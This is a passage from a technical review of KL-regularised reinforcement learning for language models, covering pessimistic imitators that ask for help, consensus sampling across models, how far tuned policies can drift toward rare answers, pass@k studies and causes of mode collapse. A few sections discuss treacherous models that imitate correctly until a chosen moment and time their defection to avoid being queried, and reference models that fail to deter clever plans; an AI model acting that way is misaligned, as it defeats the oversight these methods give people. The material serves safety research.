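The largest gap between theory and practice is computation. Solomonoff induction can give a clever plan a fairly high probability because one of its programs searches for that plan. A real network can't run a search of unlimited length. If it can't work out the plan, it may assign low probability to many of the plan's actions, and the KL divergence could be far higher than the length of the search program suggests. The higher divergence would help deter such plans, but this protection would weaken as reference models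 got better at predicting capable planners. Staying silent takes no planning, so the experiment can't measure how strong the protection is.

Robotics provides separate evidence for the first two steps. In *Posterior Behavioral Cloning*, Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues (2025) trained robot policies to match the posterior distribution over a demonstrator's behaviour, instead of only the actions in the data. These policies tried a wider range of actions where demonstrations were scarce, and they improved more under reinforcement learning than ordinary imitators did. The wider range is an advantage here because the reward measures success at the intended task. With a flawed reward, it would give reinforcement learning more ways to exploit the reward's errors.

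The paper's description of practice is out of date. It describes all leading language models as KL-regularised to a purely predictive model, but Lambert reports in *Lecture 10* that several 2026 recipes for training agents have no KL penalty.

### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the ordinary imitator with a pessimistic one, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) designed in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* for learning directly from a demonstrator. The imitator ranks its models of the demonstrator by posterior weight and keeps each model whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. It then gives each action the lowest probability that any kept model gives it. When the kept models disagree, these probabilities add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks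 the demonstrator to choose.

In a toy example, the demonstrator picks restaurant features for a travel agency's fussy clients. At one point the kept models gave one combination of features probabilities ranging from 0.11 to 0.44, so the imitator used the lowest, 0.11. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the imitator asked for help an average of 487 times per run, or on about 4% of the steps that called for a recommendation, and no client quit.

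The guarantee requires the true demonstrator to be among the models considered, with some prior weight w. If α is below δ · w, the true model stays in the kept set forever with a probability of at least 1 − δ. While it does, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator would. The second term in the earlier formula then can't be positive, so

KL(policy ‖ demonstrator) ≤ KL(policy ‖ pessimistic imitator)

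Any KL limit relative to the imitator now also applies to the demonstrator. The modified programs from the theorem's proof do no harm, because adding a model to the kept set can only lower an action's probability. The policy must also be able to decline to act, because when the models disagree, there may be no complete policy within the budget.

Nobody knows how to compute a good approximation of this imitator for a large language model. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an ensemble of models might be a start, but they are reluctant to rely on one where catastrophe is possible without a strong argument that it covers all the important possibilities. The true demonstrator is also unlikely to match any model exactly.

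The number of questions is another concern. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that

expected sum of (probability of asking)³ over all steps ≤ A · α⁻³ · (24/w + 12)

where A is the number of possible actions. The sum is finite, so questions become rarer over time, but the bound can be enormous. If all the models in the toy example start with equal weight, it is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, compared with the 487 questions the imitator actually asked.

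Researchers disagree about which figure is the better guide. In the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (michaelcohen, 2021), a forum post about the imitator, Paul Christiano imagined many bad models that each predict the demonstrator correctly until failing at a different moment. Ruling them out could take as many questions as there are models, perhaps 2¹⁰⁰ or more. Cohen replied that most wrong models would fail early, and that treacherous ones would favour the same few important moments, when one question could expose many of them. Christiano answered that a competent treacherous model would avoid moments when the imitator was likely to ask. Vanessa Kosoy sketched a different rule for when to ask. Christiano accepted that it settled the count for deterministic demonstrators, but thought the number could still be too large to be practical.

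### Agreement between models

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) describes a more practical method, related to the pessimistic imitator, that uses several existing models. The algorithm draws a response from one of k models, chosen at random, and calculates the probability that each model assigns to that response. It accepts the response with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest values divided by the average of all k. If it rejects R responses in a row, it gives no answer.

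The probability of an unsafe answer is at most R times the average for the safest s models, and nobody needs to know which models those are. If three of five models each give an unsafe answer one time in a million, setting s to 3 and R to 10 keeps the rate at or below ten in a million, even if the other two models are malicious. When s is 1, the method relies on the lowest probability that any model gives each answer, much as the pessimistic imitator does, but one bad model can block every answer.

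The method needs the safe models to give similar probabilities to the same responses. Kalai and colleagues warn that even harmless language models may overlap very little, in which case the method often refuses to answer. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) extends the method by identifying models that are unsafe for a particular task and excluding them from the group. Neither version removes mistakes that all the models share. For example, imitators trained on similar data might all give some probability to the same simple behaviour in an unfamiliar situation.

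### The cost to capability

A reference model that rules out everything people wouldn't do may also rule out useful things that are beyond their ability. Cohen and colleagues accept this, and aim for "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman performance" rather than the best possible. In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, one commenter argued that people can often judge results they couldn't produce. Someone might rightly reward a cure for malaria even if the steps towards it looked nothing like human work. Another commenter doubted that imitation is more limited than reward here, since both have to generalize from familiar cases to new ones.

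Another suggestion in the discussion was to compare summaries of responses as well as individual tokens, so that strange behaviour would stand out. With the same reference model, this can't reveal a larger divergence, because grouping responses by their summaries never increases KL. If the base model makes the token-level KL penalty for silence small, the penalty measured on summaries such as "the teacher said nothing" will be no larger.

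## How far can novelty drift under the penalty?

People call a response novel for at least three reasons. It may be a kind of response that the reference model almost never produces, such as a correct solution to a very hard problem. Its exact wording may have high surprisal. Or it may contain an idea that is new to people. A KL budget limits how often a policy can produce a rare kind of response, but it accounts for only part of average surprisal and is unrelated to whether an idea is new to people.

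A long response can be of a common kind even though its exact wording has a high surprisal. If someone asks for a children's story, a reference model might write about a lost dog half the time, even though each exact story has a probability far below one in a billion. A one-word reply that the reference model gives once in 1,000 tries is a much rarer kind of response, but its surprisal is only 6.9 nats.

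The probability of a response under either model does not measure whether people already know its content. A reference model may often suggest an unpublished idea that follows easily from common ones, yet almost never state a well-known fact that it learned poorly. Raising the fact's frequency from one response in a million to one in two requires a KL divergence of at least 6.2 nats, whereas suggesting the unpublished idea as often as before requires none.

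### Surprisal and KL

The earlier split of reverse KL into surprisal and entropy can also be written as

average surprisal = KL(π ‖ π₀) + entropy of π

Suppose the reference model's most common answer to a question has a probability of 1%. A policy that always gives this answer has zero entropy, so its KL from the reference model equals the answer's surprisal, which is log 100, or about 4.6 nats. A policy can therefore be far from the reference model in KL while giving only the most common answer.

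A policy identical to the reference model has a KL of zero, so its average surprisal under the reference model equals its entropy. With an entropy of 1 nat per token, a 200-token reply has an average surprisal of 200 nats, or a probability of about one in 10⁸⁷. Nearly every such reply is text that nobody has written before, even though the penalty is zero.

Tuning can move a policy away from the reference model while making its responses less surprising under that model. If the entropy falls from 200 nats to 150 and the KL rises from zero to 10, average surprisal drops from 200 nats to 160. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found a pattern like this in a small sample. For each of two competition problems, they took 16 responses from Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, and 16 from a version trained on verifiable rewards.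 They calculated each response's perplexity under the original model, which is the exponential of its average surprisal per token. The perplexities of the trained model's responses fell in the lower part of the range for the original model's responses.

The researchers conclude that the reference model could already produce the trained model's lines of reasoning. Perplexity is weak evidence for this because it averages over tokens. If a 1,000-token solution depends on one step that the reference model gives a one-in-a-million probability, that step adds 13.8 nats of surprisal but raises the perplexity by only 1.4%.

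KL also doesn't depend on what responses mean. If we relabel the responses one-to-one, in the same way for both models, every probability and log ratio stays the same, so the KL doesn't change either. In the earlier example, the policy that flattered half the time was 0.894 nats from its reference model. The KL would still have been 0.894 nats if the flattering answer had been a cure for a disease, or the plain answer with a spelling mistake.

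High surprisal is a poor guide to new reasoning for a similar reason. Lee, Kang and Hwang (2026) report in *SAGE* that it mostly marks unusual numbers or phrasing. They find next-token entropy somewhat more useful because it tends to be high where a solution could continue in several ways, but it also rises when a model is only restating the problem.

### The threshold for a rare good answer

Suppose the reference model gives one excellent answer with a probability of one in a billion. This answer earns a reward of 1 and every other answer earns 0. Dymetman's formula for the acceptance rate gives the excellent answer's probability under the exponential tilt:

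| β | Factor applied to the odds, exp(1/β) | Probability under the tilt |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 22,000 | 0.002% |
| 0.07 | 1.6 million | 0.16% |
| 0.05 | 490 million | 33% |
| 0.04 | 72 billion | 98.6% |

As β falls, the answer's probability rises abruptly, passing one half when β is about 1/log(1/p), where p is the answer's probability under the reference model. This threshold is 0.072 for an answer with a probability of one in a million, 0.048 for one in a billion and 0.036 for one in a trillion, so an answer that is a thousand times rarer needs only a moderately smaller β.

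At β = 0.05, the tilted policy has a KL divergence of 6.1 nats from the reference model, the minimum for any policy that gives the answer a third of the time. That is close to the lower of the two KL targets that Ziegler and colleagues used for 24-token continuations. An ordinary KL budget therefore allows a policy to often give an answer that people sampling from the reference model would never see.

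The result is very different if more common answers earn the same reward. Suppose the reference model also gives a standard correct answer 1% of the time. The tilt preserves the relative odds of answers with equal reward, so the standard answer remains ten million times as likely as the rare one at every β. The rare answer's probability therefore can't exceed one in ten million, even as β approaches zero.

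The rare answer would have to earn 16.1β more reward than the standard one to become as likely, or about 0.8 more at β = 0.05. A checker that gives 1 point to every correct proof gives an original proof no such advantage over a textbook one. The rare answer can become more likely than the common ones only where they fail or where the reward is higher for originality.

### Finding the answer in the first place

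The threshold describes the exact optimum, but training has to find that optimum from samples. Most reinforcement learning for language models is on-policy, meaning it learns from responses the current policy has just produced. If a good answer never appears among those responses, training can't reward it directly.

Training often samples only a modest number of responses per problem. One run by Yue and colleagues used 2,000 problems and drew 8 responses to each of 128 problems at every step, or about 230 responses per problem over 450 steps. If each response had a constant one-in-10,000 chance of solving a given problem, a run of this size would have about a 2% chance of producing at least one correct solution to it.

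Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States*, discuss a more general limit that Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi proved in 2025. In the worst case, finding a nearly optimal policy under the penalised objective takes a number of samples on the order of

min{C, exp(R/β)}

Here R is the maximum reward, and C is the largest factor by which the tilt multiplies any response's probability. In the one-in-a-billion example with β = 0.05, C is about 330 million and exp(R/β) is about 490 million. With β = 0.1, both are about 22,000, but even the exactly optimal policy produces the excellent answer only 0.002% of the time.

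A smaller β thus lets the optimum give the answer a higher probability, but finding that optimum takes more samples. As β approaches zero, exp(R/β) grows without limit, while C levels off at one billion, the average number of samples needed to see the answer once. Removing the penalty therefore lifts the restriction on how likely the answer may become without making it any easier to find.

The bound is for the worst case. Training can do better if success on some problems teaches the model something that helps with others.

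### Do tuned models solve what the reference model can't?

Researchers usually use pass@k to test whether a tuned model goes beyond its reference model. Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled responses is correct. Pass@1 measures how reliable a model is, and pass@k with a large k shows which problems it can solve, however rarely. Because the benchmarks have known answers, they don't test whether the model produces ideas that are new to people.

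Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on competition mathematics without a KL penalty. They used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which scores each response relative to others for the same prompt. On 821 test problems, the success rate with one attempt (pass@1) rose from 10.2% to 28.3%, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell from 69.1% to 63.9%.

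In a separate comparison on 30 problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the original model solved 23 with repeated sampling. A version trained with verifiable rewards solved 19 of the same 23 and no others. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain how many problems the original model solved, because when the researchers read its correct responses to the hardest of them, they found at least one sound solution for five of the six problems they could judge clearly.

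The KL penalty can't have caused the fall in pass@256, because training didn't use one. When Yue and colleagues added a penalty with a β of 0.001, pass@1 stayed about the same but pass@128 was much lower. Sampling 32 responses per problem instead of 8 raised pass@128, although that run was shorter and its pass@1 had not yet levelled off.

Lee and colleagues found a small difference in the other direction. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and averaged the results over three mathematics benchmarks. Pass@256 was 70.8% before reinforcement learning, 71.4% after GRPO with the penalty and 70.1% after GRPO without it. The 1.3-point gap is about as large as the variation between random seeds. Training without the penalty produced a higher reward on the training problems, which suggests overfitting. The two experiments conflict on whether the penalty narrows the range of problems a model can solve, but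 GRPO without a penalty did not solve more problems than the starting model in either experiment.

Lee and colleagues' method keeps the penalty but changes the distribution it pulls the policy towards. It multiplies the reference model's token probabilities by a guide function, which is larger where the policy is uncertain about how to continue. Compared with ordinary GRPO, this raised pass@1 from 26.6% to 28.4% and pass@256 from 71.4% to 72.9%. Keywords that indicate proof by contradiction appeared in 3.3% of correct AIME solutions, up from 0.8%. The gains are small, but they suggest that the reference distribution affects which methods a tuned model uses.

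Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, counted which individual questions each model gained or lost. They compared several tuned models with the models they started from, allowing 4,096 or 8,192 attempts at each mathematics problem and 1,024 or 2,048 at each question on most other subjects:

| Tuned model | Solved before and after | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 |
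| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 |
| Phi4-Reason-Plus-14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 |

Every model lost more questions than it gained, and the gained questions made up at most 2% of any model's successes. The original model may still be able to solve some of the gained questions, because a model that fails 8,192 times in a row could still have a success rate as high as about one in 2,700 attempts, at 95% confidence. The tests also used a sampling setting that removes the least likely tokens at each step, so the original models may give some probability to answers that the tests could never have shown.

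Some of the largest improvements were in reliability. One task was to colour a graph of 20 points so that no two connected points had the same colour. The original model solved none of these puzzles in one or two attempts, but it solved 90% of them when given 4,096 attempts. ProRL solved 88% in a single attempt. For someone who samples only one response, this is a new ability, even though the original model could already produce the solutions.

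Wu and colleagues suggest two explanations for the gains. Training may have helped the models combine operations they could already perform separately, or it may have taught them to write answers in the format the checker expects.

ProRL combined a KL penalty with occasional resets of the reference model and several other changes, so its results can't isolate the effect of the penalty. Another comparison by Wu and colleagues is more informative about sampling. They trained two copies of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same dataset, one to imitate worked solutions and the other with DAPO, an on-policy algorithm whose standard version has no KL penalty. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, pass@256 was 63.2% for the original model, 66.9% after imitation and 55.2% after DAPO.

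Yue and colleagues likewise found that a model trained on a stronger model's reasoning had a higher pass@k than its base model at every k they tested. The main limit on what the models could solve in these experiments seems to be the source of the training responses, more than the penalty.

The theory also suggests that the penalty isn't the direct cause of the lost questions. Wu and colleagues prove that with a reward of 0 or 1, the exact tilt can't lower expected pass@k for any k, because it never makes a correct response less likely. The losses must therefore come from ways that real training departs from the tilt, such as a tendency to settle on a few known answers.

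Lee and colleagues credit Wu and colleagues with a theorem that seems to conflict with this. Under that theorem, reinforcement learning with a KL penalty can't make a correct response detectable if it is too rare to detect under the reference model. The latest version of Wu and colleagues' paper contains no such theorem. The exact tilt can make such a response detectable, as it did when it raised the excellent answer from one in a billion to one in three. The difficulty is finding the response during training.

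Yuan and Xie made the search easier by changing what the model sees. They trained models to solve three kinds of puzzle one move at a time. One version saw the starting position and the list of moves so far, and the other saw only the current board. The board is a Markov state, meaning that it contains everything relevant to the next move. Both versions had a short period of supervised training followed by GRPO. Their pass@128 before and after GRPO was:

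| Model and puzzle | List of moves | Current board |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, Sudoku | 98% → 97% | 100% → 98% |
| Qwen3-4B, Sokoban | 22% → 4% | 28% → 81% |
| Qwen3-4B, Futoshiki | 5% → 7% | 11% → 85% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, Sudoku | 23% → 0% | 99% → 94% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, Sokoban | 37% → 1% | 14% → 93% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, Futoshiki | 94% → 84% | 98% → 96% |

On Futoshiki puzzles harder than those in training, Qwen3-4B's pass@128 rose from 0% to 53% when it was given the board and stayed at 0% when it was given the list of moves. Many sequences of moves lead to the same board, so a model given the board can apply what it learned from one sequence to all the others.

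The researchers didn't let the models reason in writing, because the models would then have worked out the board for themselves. The advantage may therefore be smaller for models that do reason in writing. Even so, the experiment shows that on-policy reinforcement learning can greatly extend what a model solves in 128 attempts.

None of the models in these studies has more than 32 billion parameters, so the results don't show how far training can extend what the largest models can do.

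### New solutions from familiar steps

A solution can be extremely rare even if each of its steps is familiar. Suppose a problem takes ten independent steps, and the reference model gets each one right 20% of the time, so it solves the whole problem about once in ten million attempts. If tuning raises the success rate of each step to 90%, the policy solves the problem 35% of the time. The KL is 1.15 nats per step, or 11.5 nats in total, which averages just over 0.01 nats per token in a 1,000-token solution.

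Learning the steps separately uses more KL than a tilt aimed only at the ten-step problem, which could reach the same success rate with about 5 nats. But it makes the search far easier, because the policy samples a correct response to a one-step problem about once in five attempts, whereas the ten-step problem would take about ten million. If the skills carry over, the policy can solve the ten-step problem without ever having sampled a solution to it during training. The solution could also be new to people, if nobody has tried those steps in that order.

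Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, argue that reinforcement learning does teach new skills in this way. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* tests the idea on a model whose pretraining data, chains of simple rules for rewriting symbols, the researchers knew in full. After reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct final answers, the model solved new problems that the pretrained model rarely solved even with far more attempts. Fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers helped at first, but the gains then levelled off.

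*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) reports similar evidence from Countdown, an arithmetic game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. It represents each solution as a tree of smaller calculations. After reinforcement learning, the models could solve problems with more numbers than those in training, and problems whose trees had unfamiliar shapes. They learned shallow, balanced trees before deep, lopsided ones, and remained unreliable on trees that branched mostly to the right.

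Larger models can also extend what they learn to longer chains of problems. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of existing problems so that solving the second required the answer to the first. A model with 4 billion parameters reached 69% accuracy on three-part problems after training on these pairs, compared with 40% after training on the original problems. For a model with 30 billion parameters, accuracy was 78%, compared with 58%.

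Researchers disagree about what a model must know before reinforcement learning can teach it to combine skills. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning improved performance on three- to five-part chains of algebra problems only if the earlier supervised training had included some two-part chains. Without them, performance did not improve, even though the model could solve each part separately. The paper notes that this is in tension with the findings of Yuan and colleagues.

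*Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) supports the view that separate skills can be enough for a model to learn to combine them through reinforcement learning. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model was trained on the individual skills, then trained with reinforcement learning to combine them. It scored 36.9% on the study's zero-shot test, compared with 10.5% for a model trained on worked examples of the combined task.

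The disagreement may depend on whether the policy ever succeeds by chance. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) trained models to apply four text transformations in a row, chosen from 21. Direct reinforcement learning stayed below 3% accuracy, even with twice the token budget of the alternative. After supervised practice on combinations had raised accuracy to about 40%, reinforcement learning increased it to about 50%. We would expect this if on-policy training needs some early successes. These comparisons change the training examples rather than β, so they are evidence about the search, not the penalty.

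Combining skills also works better for some tasks than for others. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) trained a model to write programs about moving objects and boxes. For combinations absent from training, such as a moving box with gravity, 60% to 70% of its programs passed every test. For qualitatively new kinds of motion, such as perfectly periodic paths, almost none did.

In *OMEGA* (2025), reinforcement learning raised accuracy on one kind of geometry problem by nearly 70 percentage points, from 13%. But gains on separate skills carried over to problems that combined them only when the skills were closely related. On matrix rank problems, the original model did unusually well on unfamiliar cases, and training made it worse at them.

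## Why do tuned models lose variety in spite of the penalty?

The exponential tilt keeps the relative probabilities of equally rewarded answers the same as in the reference model, so if the reference model colours a graph correctly in six ways, the tilted model still uses all six. In practice, tuned models usually give only one or a few of the correct answers. Researchers call this mode collapse, where a mode is a distinct kind of response that a model often gives.

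*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) shows this loss of variety in a simple task. The researchers asked Qwen2.5-3B, an open model, to pick 1 or 2 at random, and gave a reward of 1 for either number in the right format. They trained it with a KL penalty, using several values of β and several random seeds. In all but one run, the model ended up giving only one of the two numbers.

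d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, measured the loss on five kinds of problem with many correct solutions. Their checker reports which solution a response contains as well as whether it is correct. They could therefore estimate the chance that two correct responses to the same problem give different solutions. After reinforcement learning, this chance was lower in 14 of 15 comparisons for Qwen2.5-3B. On one set of Python problems, the model at first solved 73 of 128 in more than one way, and after training it did so for as few as 22.

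Leading models also give answers with very little variety. GPT-5.6 Sol coloured each of 128 graphs eight times without a mistake, but produced only 1.16 different colourings per graph on average. For Python problems with several hundred possible solutions, about 500 attempts produced between one and four of them. These figures don't measure how much reinforcement learning contributed to this lack of variety.

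Researchers have proposed three causes. The target distribution may itself be narrow, the network may be unable to represent it, or training may fail to reach it.

### A narrow target

GX-Chen and colleagues argue that the penalised objective often has a narrow optimum, so that even perfect training would produce little variety. Their argument starts from the relative probability of two responses under the tilt:

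log[πᵦ(y₁) / πᵦ(y₂)] = log[π₀(y₁) / π₀(y₂)] + [r(y₁) − r(y₂)] / β

When β is small, the last term can be enormous. Suppose two responses are equally likely under the reference model and their rewards differ by 0.1. With β at 0.001, a value that GX-Chen and colleagues describe as common, the tilt makes the higher-scoring one e¹⁰⁰ (about 2.7 × 10⁴³) times as likely. Learned reward models rarely give two responses the same score, so with a small β, a meaningless difference in score can make one response almost certain to be chosen over the other.

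If two correct answers have equal rewards, the last term is zero. So if the reference model gives one of them 99 times as often as the other, the tilt does too. Ten correct samples from either model would all be the common answer about 90% of the time.

When the less likely response has the higher reward, β determines which response the tilt favours. In one of GX-Chen and colleagues' simulations, the reference model favoured a response with a reward of 0.75 and a log probability of −4.05 over one with a reward of 1 and a log probability of −5.95. The formula predicts that the preference should switch when β equals the difference in reward divided by the difference in log probability, which is 0.25/1.90, or about 0.13. The trained policy favoured the lower-reward response at a β of 0.15 and the higher-reward one at 0.10.

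GX-Chen and colleagues dispute the common explanation that the direction of the penalty causes the loss of variety. Textbooks call reverse KL "mode-seeking" and forward KL "mass-covering". If someone fits a single bell curve to a target with two peaks, minimising reverse KL places the curve on one peak, while minimising forward KL stretches it across both. They point out that this contrast depends on the bell curve being too simple. A flexible enough model can match both peaks, and then either divergence reaches zero at the same distribution.

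They also worked out the optimum when the penalty is β times the forward KL, provided that the reference model gives some probability to a response with the highest reward:

π(y) = β · π₀(y) / (Λ − r(y))

Here Λ is a number larger than the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities sum to 1. Responses with equal rewards again keep the reference model's proportions, so changing the direction of the penalty doesn't make a rare correct answer more likely relative to a common one.

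The direction of the KL penalty matters more when rewards differ. Suppose there are only two responses, equally likely under the reference model, and their rewards differ by 0.1. At a β of 0.001, the forward-KL optimum still favours the better one heavily, by about 200 to 1, but the tilt favours it by 10⁴³ to 1.

A narrow target can explain much of the collapse under learned reward models. It explains less under verifiable rewards, because with a reward of 0 or 1 the exact tilt doesn't change the chance that two correct responses differ. A narrow target also can't account for every run of the number-picking task. The original model favoured 1, and the tilt would have kept 1 more likely than 2. Most runs collapsed onto 1, but some collapsed onto 2.

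### A target the network can't represent

Dymetman tested what happens when the tilt lies outside the policy class. The experiment uses the 27 possible sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2. The checker accepts the nine whose first and last tokens match. About 35% of the reference model's samples pass, and its last token can depend on both earlier ones. The policy is a bigram model, which conditions each token only on the previous one, so it can't reliably produce all nine accepted sequences.

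With so few sequences, Dymetman could calculate every probability and gradient exactly, so sampling noise played no part. The policy started as close to the reference model as a bigram model allows, with an entropy of about 3.1 nats. Training at different values of β gave these results:

| 1/β | Probability of the sequence 0 0 0 | Entropy of the policy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37% | 2.52 nats |
| 5 | 63% | 1.10 nats |
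| 10 | 97% | 0.22 nats |
| 20 | 99.3% | 0.06 nats |
| 100 | 99.6% | 0.04 nats |

When 1/β was 2, the policy still spread its probability over about 19 sequences. When 1/β was 5, most of the probability not on 0 0 0 was on 1 1 1 and 2 2 2.

As β shrinks, the tilt approaches the filtered model, which has an entropy of about 2.0 nats. The trained policy moved away from the filtered model, and at small β the forward KL from the filtered model to the policy was about 6.3 nats. Another bigram policy had a forward KL of only 1.0 nats, but it passed the checker just 39% of the time. A small β puts much more weight on passing than on resembling the filtered model. The same pattern appeared with eight different reference models.

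The bigram restriction explains only part of the collapse that Dymetman attributes to an unreachable target. A bigram policy that always passes can still write three different sequences, for example by fixing the first and last tokens at 0 and varying the middle one. If it writes these three in the reference model's proportions, it has a smaller KL from the reference model than a policy that always writes 0 0 0. Both policies always pass, so the more varied one has the higher penalised score at every β. The restriction accounts for the loss of six of the nine accepted sequences, but the loss of two more must come from training.

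Another of Dymetman's tests supports this reading. It removed the restriction so that the policy could represent the filtered model. Exact gradient training from the reference model still collapsed when β was small, but the collapse was much milder when training started from the solution for a larger β.

### Why training favours the answer already in front

A simple policy shows how this can happen. Give each response an adjustable number θ, called a logit, and make its probability proportional to exp(θ). Gradient ascent on average reward then changes each logit at the rate

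π(y) · [r(y) − average reward]

Two correct answers have the same term in brackets, but the more common one has the larger π(y), so its logit rises faster. As its lead grows, its logit rises faster still.

Suppose a policy starts with one correct answer at 10%, another at 5% and a wrong answer at 85%. According to the equations for training without a penalty, when the policy is right 99% of the time, it gives the first correct answer 94.6% of the time and the second 4.4%. The first answer started out twice as likely as the second and ends up about 22 times as likely. The filtered model would keep the original 2 to 1 ratio, giving the answers two thirds and one third of the time.

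A KL penalty pushes the ratio back towards its original value, but its effect on each logit is proportional to both β and π(y), so the correction is slow when β is small and slowest for answers that have become rare. Sampling slows it further, because an answer that doesn't appear in a batch gets no direct update. A chance lead early in training can grow in the same way, which would explain why some runs of the number-picking task collapsed onto 2. In a real network, responses share parameters, so the equations are only a rough guide.

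A 2023 forum post, *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*, attributed the collapse to the update rule and proposed a rule that gives each action only a finite amount of reinforcement. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, attribute it to the goal of maximising expected reward, which the KL penalty only opposes. They divide the reward for each outcome by the policy's probability of producing it, so that rare correct outcomes receive more reward. The penalty is then no longer needed to prevent collapse and only keeps the policy near the reference model.

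d'Aliberti and colleagues draw the line differently. They show that a reward of 0 or 1 permits concentration but doesn't itself favour it, and they attribute the concentration to the process of optimisation. For equally rewarded answers this seems the more exact description.

They also tested a remedy for the feedback loop. Their method stores each new correct solution that training produces for a problem, then trains the model on all the stored solutions to that problem with equal weight, however often the current policy produces each one. Adding this replay method to Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, raised both average pass@8 and average variety for all three model sizes in the main experiments.

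Replay also adds extra training on correct answers, so this result alone doesn't confirm the feedback explanation. Better evidence comes from comparing two versions of replay, one that weighted all stored solutions equally and one that weighted each by how often the policy had produced it. For a 0.5-billion-parameter model, equal weights yielded 0.32 more distinct correct solutions per problem in eight attempts, with no measurable difference in pass@8. Reinforcing common solutions more thus reduces variety, even when the model keeps training on rare ones.

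### When collapse also lowers accuracy

Concentration can eventually reduce accuracy as well. In *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, Huang, Xu and Li (2026) trained Qwen and Phi models with five standard methods. In each case accuracy improved for a while and then dropped abruptly, including in runs with a KL penalty. They group responses into "strategies", which are sets of responses whose training updates reinforce one another. Under assumptions about the learning rate and response length, they prove that GRPO and two similar algorithms concentrate nearly all of the probability for a prompt's responses on one strategy.

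They also prove that no fixed KL penalty can always prevent this. If the best strategy's reward exceeds the second best's by enough relative to β, the optimal policy puts almost all its probability on the best strategy. This follows from the same formula for relative probabilities, applied to strategies instead of responses.

The theorem treats each strategy as a unit with a single fixed reward, which can exaggerate the effect. Suppose the reference model uses two strategies equally often, and they succeed 90% and 60% of the time. If each strategy's reward is its success rate, a β of 0.01 favours the better one by about 10¹³ to 1. But in the exact tilt, each response has its own reward, and at such a small β the result is almost the same as the filtered model, which uses the two strategies in a ratio of 3 to 2. The theorem is therefore better evidence about the simplified setting, where each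 strategy has one reward, than about the true optimum of the penalised objective.

### Weighting the two parts of the penalty separately

Reverse KL equals cross-entropy (average surprisal) minus entropy, so the usual penalty gives both terms the same weight. In 2025, Slocum and colleagues proposed weighting them separately.

With weight b on cross-entropy and weight t on entropy, the objective is

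average reward − b · average surprisal + t · entropy

GX-Chen and colleagues derive the optimum for an equivalent objective, which adds an entropy bonus to the usual KL penalty. In terms of b and t, it is proportional to

π₀(y)^(b/t) · exp(r(y)/t)

When b and t both equal β, this is the ordinary tilt. When t is larger than b, the optimum flattens the reference model's probabilities. If t is twice b, a 99 to 1 ratio between the probabilities of two correct answers becomes about 10 to 1. Ten correct samples then include the rarer answer about 62% of the time, compared with 10% under the ordinary tilt.

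The drawback is that the formula flattens every ratio, including those between good and bad text. A garbled response that was a million times less likely than a fluent one becomes only a thousand times less likely if both earn the same reward. Garbled responses far outnumber fluent ones, so together they could take up much of the probability. A higher t also makes the reward less effective at excluding them.

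GX-Chen and colleagues' method avoids some of this by changing the target only for good responses, meaning those whose reward is above a threshold. In each batch, it picks the good response with the highest probability under the reference model, then treats every other good response as though it had the same reward and reference probability. This removes the differences between good responses in the cross-entropy part of the penalty but keeps the entropy part, so the ideal target gives all of them equal probability.

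On the number-picking task, many runs with this method gave 1 and 2 almost equally often. The gains were smaller on creative prompts, where the researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B and counted the distinct kinds of answer in ten samples. The original model averaged 4.01 kinds, and GRPO averaged 3.96. The new method averaged 4.14 with a reverse-KL penalty and 4.62 with a forward-KL penalty. On another measure, based on how far apart the answers were in meaning, the new method did not improve on GRPO.

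Any positive weight on the KL penalty guarantees one kind of variety. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the penalised optimum gives some probability to every response the reference model can produce, and describes this as avoiding mode collapse. But a policy can meet that condition and still give one answer 99.9999% of the time.

### Trials of forward KL and a stronger penalty

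Some experimental evidence supports the case against reverse KL. *The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports that models trained with reverse KL, or with no penalty, could solve only about 85% of the problems they had solved before training. The paper also tests two replacements, forward KL and the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares each of two distributions with their average.

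Before training, the method samples the reference model's answers to every prompt and separates the prompts that model almost always answers correctly from the rest. For each of these easy prompts, it saves a correct response and uses it to calculate the new penalty. With forward KL, this amounts to training the policy to keep giving the saved response. On the harder prompts, the method trains the policy for reward with no penalty. It improved on GRPO in both pass@1 and pass@k across mathematics and database-query tasks, with models of 7 to 32 billion parameters.

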